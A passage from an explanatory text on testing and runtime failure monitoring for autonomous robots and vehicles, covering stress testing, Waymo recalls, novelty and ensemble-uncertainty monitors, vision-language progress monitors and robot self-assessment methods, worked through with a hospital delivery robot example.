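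Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, usually defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found significantly more of these than random simulation did, and those it found were more probable. In a 2018 follow-up, Lee and colleagues simulated ACAS X alongside the older system it was meant to replace, and found encounters that only the new system failed to resolve. The search targeted only cases where the new system did worse, so it doesn't show which is safer overall, but such examples are useful to anyone about to install an update. A similar comparison might have caught Waymo's August release driving away from a school bus where the previous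 release stayed stopped.

Anthony Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that the method tends to find collisions that no driver could have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. They got a wider and more useful set by building knowledge about driving into the reward. The hospital would similarly want to exclude cases where a person walks into a stationary robot. The ranking is also only as good as the probabilities the team assigned to the disturbances. The search program is itself an approximate planner and can miss a failure that requires a long sequence of unpromising steps, so the robot may be unsafe even if the search finds nothing.

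### When the simulator shares the robot's mistakes

More fundamentally, the simulator may share the robot's false assumptions. Suppose the team builds its simulated pedestrians from the recordings it used to train the prediction model. Nobody in those recordings pushes a bed, so nobody in the simulator does either, and the predictions look excellent while a million simulated trips reveal no trouble with beds. Uber's software was designed on the assumption that pedestrians cross only near marked crossings. A simulator with the same assumption would never have included someone crossing elsewhere, as the woman Uber's car killed in Tempe was doing.

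The team can partly address this problem by running the new software on real sensor recordings and comparing its predictions with what people did. This is a fair test of the predictions, but it tests the robot's actions reliably only until the new planner's path separates from the recorded one. If the new planner turns left where the old one went straight on, the nurses in the recording still walk as though the robot had gone straight on.

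The team can also test the robot's responses by staging failures. A porter can push an empty bed at the robot, someone can lock a door that the map shows as open, and a technician can jam a tube in the compartment. These trials use the real sensors, wheels and floor, but they cover only failures the team has thought of. Dangerous trials need a dummy in place of a person, and volunteers who know what is coming may behave differently from a porter in a hurry.

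A limited pilot can reveal conditions for failure that nobody listed. The robot might start in one corridor, at low speed, carrying empty tubes, with an attendant beside it. The hospital would then extend the route in stages. The attendant makes the pilot safer but less realistic, since people may give an attended robot more room, as they probably did in the cafeteria experiments. A month in one corridor also provides little evidence about how the robot will handle the lifts.

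In their survey of robot safety, Kim and colleagues suggest asking what each result supports and what it doesn't prove. They distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, and don't count a high task completion rate as evidence of safety unless it is tied to a specific hazard. By that standard, 4,000 deliveries provide little evidence of how the robot behaves around beds if nobody recorded how many beds it encountered.

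### How much a clean record is worth

After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$. For 300 runs, the bound is about 1% with no failures and 1.6% with one.

The bound applies only to the conditions that the runs sampled, but the hospital can stage a rare condition and bound the failures it causes with far fewer trials. Suppose the robot meets a fast-moving bed on one trip in 1,000. After 300 staged trials with beds without a failure, its failure rate in that condition is probably below 1%, so beds should cause a failure on at most one trip in 100,000. The hospital would need about 300,000 ordinary trips without a failure to get the same bound, which would take about 20 years at 40 trips a day. The estimate from staged trials holds only if the staged beds are like real ones and the one-in-1,000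 figure is right.

Runs also have to be independent, which 300 trials in one evening with the same porter and lighting are not. If the light that evening happens to suit the camera, all 300 will succeed together, so at worst they provide only as much evidence as a single trial.

Software changes can also make earlier test runs obsolete. If the team finds a failure, fixes it and then reports 300 clean runs, only the runs since the fix count. A change elsewhere in the software can have the same effect. Even if Waymo's cars had passed many school buses correctly before the August release, that record would have been little evidence about the new prediction method.

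### Repairs at Waymo

Waymo's record in 2026 shows why testing a repair only against the incidents that exposed the failure isn't enough, even for a company with extensive data and full control of its fleet.

Waymo found the school-bus problem itself. It traced the first known event to 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. Engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo sent the fix to every affected car between 5 and 17 November, after validation that NHTSA's recall file describes as successful. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

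A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the update. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Austin schools recorded 19 violations and Atlanta schools recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

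The later violations may have a different cause from the original fault. The fix stopped cars from putting the bus's progress ahead of staying still, but a car can also pass a school bus for other reasons, such as failing to see the stop arm. The regulator is still investigating the causes. Children getting off the bus face the same hazard whatever the cause, so the team needs to test a repair against every cause it can find.

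The freeway incidents follow a similar pattern. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The others come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones | Restricted freeway driving, then changed its operations to handle closures better |
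| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Restricted freeway driving again, and updated the software from 16 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Released an update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Stopped freeway driving nationwide after California banned it |

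The June recall gave two possible reasons for the defect. The software may have failed to recognise a construction zone, or it may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update addressed both. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which limits the harm even if the other two fixes fail. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

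The November recall may concern a different fault. It covers closed lanes in general and includes Waymo's sixth-generation system, whereas the June recall covered construction zones and only the fifth generation. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid closed" lanes, which is similar to the June defect but doesn't establish that the two share a cause. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane events and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Rivers notes that Waymo still had no fix on 30 November and was keeping the cars off freeways.

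The dates also show that the cars in a fleet are far from independent tests. At least 15 of the 24 incidents in the table happened on three days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same roadworks, so a thousand safe passes at one site are much weaker evidence than safe passes at a thousand different sites. Because failures cluster, though, the first car to go wrong can serve as a warning to the rest.

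Waymo's overall crash record is nevertheless very good, if its comparison with human drivers is fair. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure depends on how Waymo chose the comparison, and it predates the autumn incidents.

That average doesn't reflect the closed-lane incidents, because none of the 11 between 1 October and 9 November caused a collision. The people working behind the cones need to know how often a car that meets a closed lane drives into it. California kept the cars off its freeways while they continued to carry passengers on city streets, which is consistent with both the crash record and the closed-lane incidents.

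## Detecting trouble from inputs, actions and model uncertainty

A monitor can examine the robot's inputs, its models' predictions, its planned actions or its progress on the task to look for failures that testing missed.

### Distance from the training data

A neural network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called *features*, before it produces an output. Images that the network treats alike have similar features. A novelty monitor compares the features of each new image with those of the training images and raises an alarm when they are too far apart.

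Some features vary much more than others, so the monitor usually measures distance relative to each feature's normal variation. Suppose two features average 4 and 10 in the training data, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and a new image has values of 5 and 10.5. The first value is 1 standard deviation from its average and the second is 5, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+5^2}$, or about 5.1. Without the scaling, the first feature would seem more unusual than the second. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for features that rise and fall together. Other monitors measure the distance to the most similar training example.

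This check can catch objects that a classifier confidently mislabels. For example, the laundry cage that the robot's classifier took for a wheelchair is 40 centimetres wider than any wheelchair in the training data, so the check flags it immediately. The check also adds little computation, because the robot's network already produces the features.

The monitor misses any change that the features leave out. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, point out that these methods depend heavily on the quality of the learned features. For example, a network trained to find people need not represent how slippery the floor is. The monitor also misses changes in what a familiar sight means, such as when volunteers who don't step aside start wearing the porters' blue uniforms.

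### Unfamiliar scenes that turn out fine

A more basic problem is that a policy can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on novel ones. Agia tested several monitors on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. With boxes of familiar sizes, a monitor based on the policy's own features caught only 25% of failures, though this figure probably comes from few failures because the policy succeeded in 91% of runs. With unfamiliar boxes, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs, and the monitor raised an alarm on every success. Two monitors that used features from other networks caught all the failures with familiar boxes, but they also raised an alarm on every success with unfamiliar ones.

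In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain why an unfamiliar scene does not reliably predict failure. A capable policy can often handle a scene it has never encountered, and taking over from it then is unnecessary and disruptive. A policy can also fail in a familiar scene because an object slips, something blocks the camera or small errors in its movements build up.

Both problems would occur in the hospital. If staff put up Christmas decorations, a novelty monitor might raise an alarm in every corridor until they come down, even though the robot drives past them without difficulty. But if a tube slips out of its holder in the robot's most familiar corridor, the same monitor would probably not raise an alarm.

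The distinction also matters when reading test results. Ward and colleagues tested their monitor on a task of pushing a T-shaped block into a slot, and altered the block's colour or friction to make the policy fail. All 2,048 altered runs in the test failed, and all 512 unaltered runs were normal, so a monitor that detected only the alteration would have got a perfect score. A buyer should therefore ask how many unfamiliar but successful runs a test included.

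### Disagreement among separately trained models

Another approach is to train an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training pushes the models towards the same answer where data are plentiful, but not where there are none, so a wide spread of answers suggests that the training data don't support them.

Suppose the hospital robot has five models that each predict how far a person will move along the corridor in the next second. All distances are in metres, and the spread is the standard deviation of the five predictions.

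| Person | Five predictions | Average | Spread | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse walking | 1.38, 1.41, 1.40, 1.43, 1.38 | 1.40 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Child in a toy car | 0.6, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0, 2.3 | 1.50 | 0.61 | 2.1 |
| Porter pushing an empty bed | 1.38, 1.42, 1.40, 1.41, 1.39 | 1.40 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.2 metres, the robot continues past the nurse without raising an alarm. It raises one for the child because the toy car is unlike anything in the recordings, so the five models' predictions differ widely. It raises none for the porter, even though all five predictions are about 60 centimetres short. The porter's head and shoulders look like those of anyone walking, and none of the recordings shows a bed, so all five models have learned to predict walking pace.

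A simple identity shows what disagreement leaves out. If the models predict $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_M$, with average $\bar{y}$, and the true value is $y$, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y)^2 = (\bar{y} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{y})^2$$

The left side is the models' average squared error. On the right, the first term is the error they share and the second is their disagreement. For the bed, the shared error contributes 0.36 and the disagreement 0.0002, so the monitor can measure less than a thousandth of the total. Training fifty models instead of five would not help, because they would all lack the same recordings.

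Five full models also take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Designers often reduce this by training small predictors on top of a single large network, but the predictors then share any blind spots in that network.

### Separating noise from ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain even when the model has nothing more to learn. At a T-junction where people turn left and right equally often, a perfect model would give each direction a 50% chance. A monitor that responded to every uncertain prediction would raise an alarm at every such junction.

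An ensemble can separate this kind of noise from a lack of knowledge. Let $H$ be the entropy of a prediction, which is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. The disagreement is

$$H(\text{average of the predictions}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

If all five models predict a 50% chance of each direction, the average prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. If three models are certain of left and two are certain of right, the average prediction is 60% left, with an entropy of 0.97 bits, while each separate prediction has an entropy of zero. The disagreement is then 0.97 bits, so an alarm makes sense.

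*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a closely related formula to make a world model safer to rely on. Its system, UNISafe, checks each action a robot proposes. A backup policy takes over if the world model predicts that the action could lead to an unavoidable failure, or if an ensemble's predictions of the action's outcome differ too much.

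In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The test covered 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety check | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| World model alone | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| World model and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| World model and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

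The measure in the last row combines uncertainty from noise with uncertainty from the model's limited knowledge. It prevented slightly more failures, but the robot held back so often that it finished fewer tasks than with no check.

### How a world model hides its own ignorance

An uncertainty check can also miss trouble because world models often predict something ordinary when given a strange input. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a world model's training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it showed the car jumping to a safe place nearby.

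A monitor that checks only the predicted state can miss danger when the car's position looks normal. In a related test, a novelty check on predicted states detected 56% of the unsafe situations. A check that also considered the action leading to each state detected 87%, and one based on disagreement between predictions of the step itself detected 95%.

The problem gets worse over longer predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained five predictors alongside a widely used type of world model that learns from images. The model predicted 50 steps ahead in four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, the sequence tended to drift back towards states common in training. The five predictors then agreed again, even though the predicted sequence was moving further from what would really have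 happened. In contrast, when models predicted joint positions and speeds directly, their disagreement grew along with their errors.

Part of the evidence for the drift toward familiar states comes from reading plots, which Berger and colleagues present as observation rather than proof. They still found disagreement informative about a single step. A monitor could therefore record the highest disagreement along a predicted path, since a low value at the end may be misleading. The drift can also make a plan look too good if the familiar states happen to have high rewards, which gives a planner another error to exploit.

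In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed a case in which the models in an ensemble made similar wrong predictions until a simulated car crashed. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of the car, then added a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's score, which measures disagreement within the ensemble, stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Across the whole floor, the score was no higher inside the zone than outside it. The zone changed only how the car moved, so the images and steering commands there still resembled the training data.

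In contrast, when Cao and Bansal tried the same monitor on a simulated robot arm placing a globe on a shelf next to a vase, it raised alarms so often that the arm frequently stalled. They suggest that the models disagreed more because the task was more complicated.

They also made 480 runs with a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. UNISafe prevented many failures when the arm made a sudden, forceful throw, which was an unfamiliar action. It did much worse when the camera images arrived late, so that each one looked normal but was out of date. With late images, Cao and Bansal's alternative, which compares each prediction with the next observation, prevented at least twice as many failures as any other method they tested. The alternative took about 40 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics processor. UNISafe took about 17, no more than the same filter without the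 disagreement check.

Instead of an ensemble, Ward and colleagues use one world model that predicts a range for each feature of the next image, and their monitor raises an alarm when the ranges are unusually wide. They trained the model only on normal runs, including recordings of two-armed robots handling cables in data centres. It has fewer than 600,000 adjustable parameters, about a twentieth as many as the next-best learned method, and its failure detection rate was 3.8% better than that method's. A model this small could run on the hospital robot, but its ranges might not widen for an empty bed. A survey by Kim and colleagues lists intervention triggered by uncertainty among the immature parts of robot safety.

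### Plans that keep changing

A monitor can also check the robot's planned actions. Many learned policies plan a sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If one plan passes a bed on the left, the next on the right and the next on the left again, something is probably wrong.

Comparing one plan with the next isn't enough, because a policy may choose at random between two good options. Agia's test instead draws a batch of plans each time and compares the two batches over the period that both cover. Suppose half of the first batch passes on the left and half on the right, and the whole of the next batch passes on the left. Half of the probability has moved, for a score of 0.5. If the plans instead switch entirely from left to right, the score is 1. The test adds up these scores over the run, so a robot that makes up its mind once scores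 0.5, while one that switches sides five times scores 5. The alarm threshold comes from the totals in successful runs. (Agia's actual measures of distance also take account of how far apart the actions are.)

This catches erratic behaviour, often quickly, and needs no examples of failure. In the box-closing task, it caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm on 6% of successes, across familiar and unfamiliar boxes combined. The policy has to generate a batch of plans at every step instead of one, though a graphics processor can generate them in parallel.

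The consistency test misses policies that are consistently wrong. A robot that heads steadily for the wrong laboratory, or stands still in front of a closed door, has consistent plans. In simulations where most failures were of this kind, the test caught only 44% of failures.

A long run can also produce a high total without anything going wrong, since every step adds to it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* argues that running totals recognise failed runs largely because those runs last longer. The two papers also report very different results for the consistency test on the same block-pushing data. Agia reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) above 90%. The later paper reports 71%, after averaging over a range of thresholds and choosing how many recent steps to count. Because the result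 depends so much on the scoring method, it is a weak basis for choosing a monitor.

### A second model that watches progress

Consistent but useless behaviour is easier for an outside observer to recognise. Agia's Sentinel system adds a *vision-language model*, a general-purpose model that can answer questions about images. The model takes a description of the task, the camera images so far, the time elapsed and the time allowed, and classifies the robot as still on course or failing.

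GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, needs the whole series of images to tell failures from successes. When Agia gave it a single image from the box-closing task, it classed every run as a failure. With video, it correctly classed 91% of successful runs and 77% of failed ones. It was weakest at detecting erratic movements, which can be hard to see.

The two checks therefore complement each other, so Sentinel runs both and raises an alarm if either does. On the simulated tasks where the consistency test alone caught 44% of failures, the two together caught 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that had to push a chair under a table, using 10 successful and 10 failed runs.

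| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Action consistency | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sentinel (either one) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

With only 10 failures in the sample, catching all 10 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monitor that misses about a quarter of failures.

The vision-language model is also slow. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, and the hospital robot could travel 14 metres in that time. Newer models may well be faster, but this kind of check is better suited to problems that develop over minutes, such as a robot waiting outside a lift that never comes. Agia therefore assigns urgent failures to the consistency test. Even so, Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them, so some alarms will come too late to prevent harm.

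A general-purpose model may also explain away a sign of failure, as agents often did in the LEAF tests. On the hospital robot, the model may receive no sign of failure if the camera shows only the outside of a closed sample compartment.

### Requiring two signs, or accepting either

FIPER, the monitor from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are also scattered. This avoids many alarms over harmless novelty.

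The novelty check uses two small networks that take the policy's features as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on observations from successful runs to reproduce the first one's outputs. The outputs stop matching closely when an observation is unlike those in training, so the difference between them measures novelty. FIPER needed only 10 to 50 successful runs per task to train and calibrate its checks.

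FIPER's check on actions draws a batch of plans, sorts the actions into bins and calculates their entropy to measure how scattered they are. Standard deviation would be misleading because it can be higher when the policy has clear options than when it has none. Suppose half the plans pass a bed 50 centimetres to the left of the corridor's centre line and half pass 50 centimetres to the right. The policy has two clear options, and the standard deviation is 50 centimetres. If ten plans are instead spread evenly from 45 centimetres left to 45 right, the policy has no clear option, but the standard deviation is only 29 centimetres. Entropy is higher when the policy is undecided. With bins 10 centimetres wide, it is 1 bit in the first case and 3.3 bits in the second.

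Suppose each of the two checks catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 20% of successes, independently of the other. Raising an alarm only when both checks agree catches 81% of failures, with false alarms on 4% of successes. Raising one when either check fires catches 99% of failures, with false alarms on 36% of successes. Real signals overlap, so the measured figures differ. FIPER's averages over three simulated and two real tasks are below, with alarm times given as a share of the longest permitted run.

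| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Lower | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either sign | Lower | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Both signs | Higher | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either sign | Higher | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The first and last rows make the fairest comparison because they catch about the same share of failures. Accepting either sign moves the alarm from 30% to 20% of the way through the run, but raises the share of successful runs with a false alarm from 35% to 57%. The extra false alarms are easier to accept if the robot can respond to an alarm by just slowing down.

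Even a 35% false-alarm rate is high, since 40 trips a day, nearly all successful, would produce about 14 false alarms. An ordinary day should produce fewer because the tests deliberately included altered conditions.

Requiring both signs can also make FIPER miss trouble, because a policy can be confident in an unfamiliar scene. If the robot encounters an empty bed for the first time and every plan in the batch passes in front of it, the observations are unfamiliar but the actions are not scattered, so FIPER raises no alarm. It can also raise no alarm when the actions are scattered but the corridor is familiar.

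FIPER averaged 78% balanced accuracy, higher than any of the four earlier methods it was compared with. The best of those averaged 69%, and Agia's consistency test averaged 68%. FIPER's results ranged from 66% on sorting blocks to 96% on pushing a chair. The researchers used the settings that worked best for each method across these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat higher than they would be on a new task.

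### A signal from inside the policy

EqC, published in October 2026, detects possible trouble from how a policy arrives at an action. The policy starts with random numbers and refines them into an action in a series of steps, ten by default, each of which raises a learned score called the *energy*. Training on human demonstrations also determines how much the energy should rise during these steps. If it rises by a different amount, the policy is probably in a situation that the demonstrations don't cover well.

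The check compares the remaining rise with the rise expected from training. When divided by the squared distance between the starting numbers and the final action, the remaining rise should be 3.6 at the start, 1.6 at the halfway point and 0 at the end. If it is 2.4 at the halfway point, the mismatch there is 0.8. The score is the average mismatch over all the steps, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score stays too high for several plans in a row. The final energy alone would be a poor substitute because, in the simulated tests below, it ranked failed runs above successful ones only 52% to 65% of the time, depending on how many plans in a row had to exceed the threshold.

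Zhang and colleagues tested the score on the original simulated tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which alters those tasks by moving cameras, changing the lighting and in other ways. They compared the score with Diff-DAgger, an earlier method that adds noise to a finished action and measures how well the policy can remove it.

| Policy and monitor | Failed run ranked above successful run | Failures caught | False alarms |
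|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, Diff-DAgger | 84% | 61% | 10% |
| EqC policy, Diff-DAgger | 89% | 73% | 9% |
| EqC policy, EqC score | 92% | 78% | 9% |

More than half of the improvement came from changing the policy, since Diff-DAgger also did better on the EqC policy. The new score added 5 percentage points to the share of failures caught. The comparison between policies is imperfect because each policy produces its own set of failures, and some failures are easier to detect than others.

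Zhang and colleagues recorded 25 successful and 25 failed runs of a real two-armed robot stacking blocks. On average, the EqC score stayed low in the successful runs and rose early in the failed ones, while Diff-DAgger's scores for the two groups overlapped for most of the run. The gap between the EqC averages is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many individual failures an alarm would catch.

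They then used the alarm to decide when a person should take over and demonstrate a recovery, and retrained the policy on those demonstrations, much as DAgger does. On block stacking, success rose from 0% to 96.7% after 30 recoveries. When a skilled operator decided when to step in, with the same starting policy and amount of data, success reached only 58.3%. Each figure averages three repetitions of 20 trials. The alarms evidently came at useful moments for learning, though these results don't measure how many failures the alarm missed.

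In another test, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra took the person's place after practising on the robot. Six of its recoveries raised success at folding a garment from 30% to 100%, though over only 20 trials.

EqC's main drawback for a hospital is that nobody can add it to a finished robot, because the policy has to learn the energy. It also raised the average time to produce a plan from 432 to 544 milliseconds on three real tasks. Zhang and colleagues can hide the extra delay by computing the next plan while the robot carries out the current one, but the plan then starts from older observations, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers more than half a metre in 544 milliseconds.

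## Checking assumptions and estimating the chance of success

The simplest check on a model is to compare its prediction with what happened. This can expose errors that don't show up in the model's own output. For example, five models might all predict that a porter pushing an empty bed will move at walking pace. Their agreement doesn't reveal a problem, but a second later the bed is about 60 centimetres further along than they predicted.

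### What a surprise shows

Suppose the hospital robot predicts that crossing the main lobby will take 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5, and it takes 58. The error is 18 seconds, or 3.6 standard deviations. If the model is right and crossing times follow a bell curve, a crossing this slow should happen about once in 6,300 attempts, or once every five months at 40 crossings a day.

The surprise is therefore strong evidence that the model doesn't describe this crossing. (Real delays may also have a longer tail than the bell curve, which would itself be an error in the model.) The surprise doesn't show whether the cause was a worn wheel, a crowd or a visitor who stood in front of the robot, so it is little help in predicting the next crossing. But the robot can react before this crossing ends, because once it has spent 55 seconds in the lobby, the error is certain to be at least 3 standard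 deviations.

Small errors can be just as informative if they all go the same way. A crossing of 44 seconds is only 0.8 standard deviations slower than expected, and about one crossing in five should be slower still. But independent errors tend to cancel out, so the average of 20 crossings should have a standard deviation of only $5/\sqrt{20}$, or 1.1 seconds. An average of 44 seconds over 20 crossings in a row is therefore about as surprising as a single crossing of 58 seconds. It also suggests a lasting change, such as a worn wheel or a busier lobby, so the next crossing will probably be slow too.

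Errors can also be smaller than the model predicts. If every crossing takes between 39 and 41 seconds, a predicted standard deviation of 5 seconds is too large, and the robot will allow more time than it needs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects both kinds of mismatch. It first finds each result's percentile in the predicted distribution. A 44-second crossing, for example, is at the 79th percentile. If the model is right, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. The test measures how far they depart from an even spread and gives a *p-value*, the probability of a departure at least as large if the model were right.

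Guerra, Guidi and colleagues (2025), in *Model Proficiency in Centralized Multi-Agent Systems*, applied a version of this test to four simulated sensors that measured their distance from a moving target. Obstacles added 2.7 metres to one sensor's readings and 7 centimetres to another's. One tracking model allowed for the obstacles, while the other assumed that every sensor had a clear view. Both models had the same estimated accuracy, but only the first model's actual errors matched the estimate. The p-values also distinguished the two models. This was an easy case because the larger error was more than five times the sensors' normal noise, but it shows why a model's estimate of its own accuracy can't replace a comparison with real results.

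The same comparison can help a robot choose between models. The hospital might keep one model for quiet hours and another for visiting hours, and use whichever has predicted more accurately over the past few minutes. However, Guerra and colleagues assume that one of the available models is correct, which a hospital could not count on.

### Learning what broken assumptions cost

A surprise shows that a model is wrong, but not whether the samples will be late. One way to find out is to record how much similar problems delayed the robot in the past. *Assumption-alignment tracking* does this, in a method that Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, give a fuller version, which has four steps:

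1. The designers list what the robot's programs assume about their inputs, such as a clear camera image, and about their outputs, such as a map that doesn't change from one moment to the next. A failure table already contains much of this list.
2. They write a checker for each assumption, which returns yes or no, or a number. They also add *progress checkers*, such as the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered.
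3. The robot attempts the task many times, including under conditions that break some assumptions. For each moment of each run, the program stores the checkers' results and a ratio: the time that the rest of the run took, divided by the time the planner expected it to take.
4. In use, the program finds the stored moments that most resemble the present one, and applies their ratios to the planner's current estimate.

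Suppose the hospital robot has been travelling for 5 minutes, the planner expects another 10, and the laboratory wants the samples within 20. The robot will be on time if the ratio is at most 1.5. The five most similar moments have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, which give total times of 16, 17, 19, 22 and 25 minutes. Three of the five are within the limit, so the estimated chance of success is 60%. (The actual method gives more weight to closer matches.)

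*Can you do this?* describes a simpler method, which multiplies the success rates of the separate steps. If loading succeeds 99% of the time, the corridors 98%, the lift 95% and the handover 99%, the trip succeeds 91% of the time. This is easy to explain to a nurse, but it assumes the steps fail independently, and a power cut could both stop the lift and lock the doors. The program also gives any basic action the robot has never tried a placeholder success rate of 50%. Assumption-alignment tracking avoids both problems by learning from whole runs, but those runs must be collected first.

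Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze to a charger within a time limit. Some of the assumptions were about hardware, such as that the robot moves straight when told to, and others were about the planner's shortcuts, such as that it can find a path within 1,500 rounds of search. The researchers disturbed the camera and wheels together in 41 runs in each of four mazes, using two mazes for training and two for testing. They also added three test runs in which something changed after about a minute.

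They report accurate predictions in this task, in a second simulated maze and with a real robot arm that arranged blocks. Testing in new mazes is a fair check on whether the method works in new places. It shows much less about new kinds of fault, because the training and test runs had the same kinds of camera and wheel faults. If the stored runs contain nothing like the present problem, even the closest matches may be very different from it.

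Unlike a probability alone, the checkers also show which assumption failed. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) uses this information to explain a robot's behaviour. Telling a hospital technician that the wheels are slower than expected would help far more than reporting a 60% chance of success. But every checker takes work to write, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that designers could instead spend that effort making the robot better at its job.

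### Forecasting again only after a surprise

A robot can also estimate its chances by simulating the trip many times and counting the successes. This needs no record of past failures, but it takes a lot of computation, and a forecast made at the start goes out of date if someone closes a corridor. Repeating the simulation every second would waste most of the computation.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a compromise called *event-triggered generalized outcome assessment* (ET-GOA). Before the task, the program simulates it, stores the range of predicted observations for every time step, and calculates a confidence score. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction. It simulates the rest of the task from the present state, replaces the stored predictions and reports a new confidence score only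 when an observation is surprising enough.

The measure of surprise is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. Suppose the hospital robot predicts how many people it will find in a corridor:

| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 40% | 20% | 8% | 2% |

If the robot finds three people, the less likely outcomes are four and five, with a total probability of 10%. If it finds four, only five is less likely, at 2%. Conlon and colleagues set the trigger at 5%, so the robot would forecast again after finding four people but not after finding three. Even with a perfect model, it would find four or more on 10% of visits and run an unnecessary simulation. This only uses computing time, so it matters much less than a false alarm that stops the robot.

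In a simulated test of this approach, a vehicle had to deliver cargo to any one of three places on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters could disable the vehicle, and dust made its movements less predictable. The vehicle chose the destination with the highest confidence and could change its choice after each new forecast. When the obstacles stayed put, forecasting once and forecasting after surprises worked equally well, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved at the tenth step without the vehicle's knowledge, forecasting after surprises led to significantly more deliveries than forecasting once or choosing at random. Each result comes from 100 attempts per method. In a further test, confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared.

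The test suited the method in two ways. The trigger monitored the numbers of craters and dust zones in view, which were what changed. The vehicle's simulator correctly modeled how the vehicle moves and lacked only the new obstacles, which the vehicle could see from ten squares away. The test is comparable to a hospital robot finding a corridor closed, but not to a robot's brakes becoming weaker.

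### Scoring each part of a decision

A low chance of success can have several causes that need different repairs. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides a robot's confidence into five scores, an approach called *factorized machine self-confidence* (FaMSeC).

| Score | Question for the hospital robot | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the task | Does the reward match what the laboratory wants? | No general method |
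| Model validity | Do recorded trips fit the model's predictions? | Statistical tests, such as the surprise measure in ET-GOA |
| Solver quality | Does the planner do nearly as well as a much stronger one? | Compare the rewards of the two |
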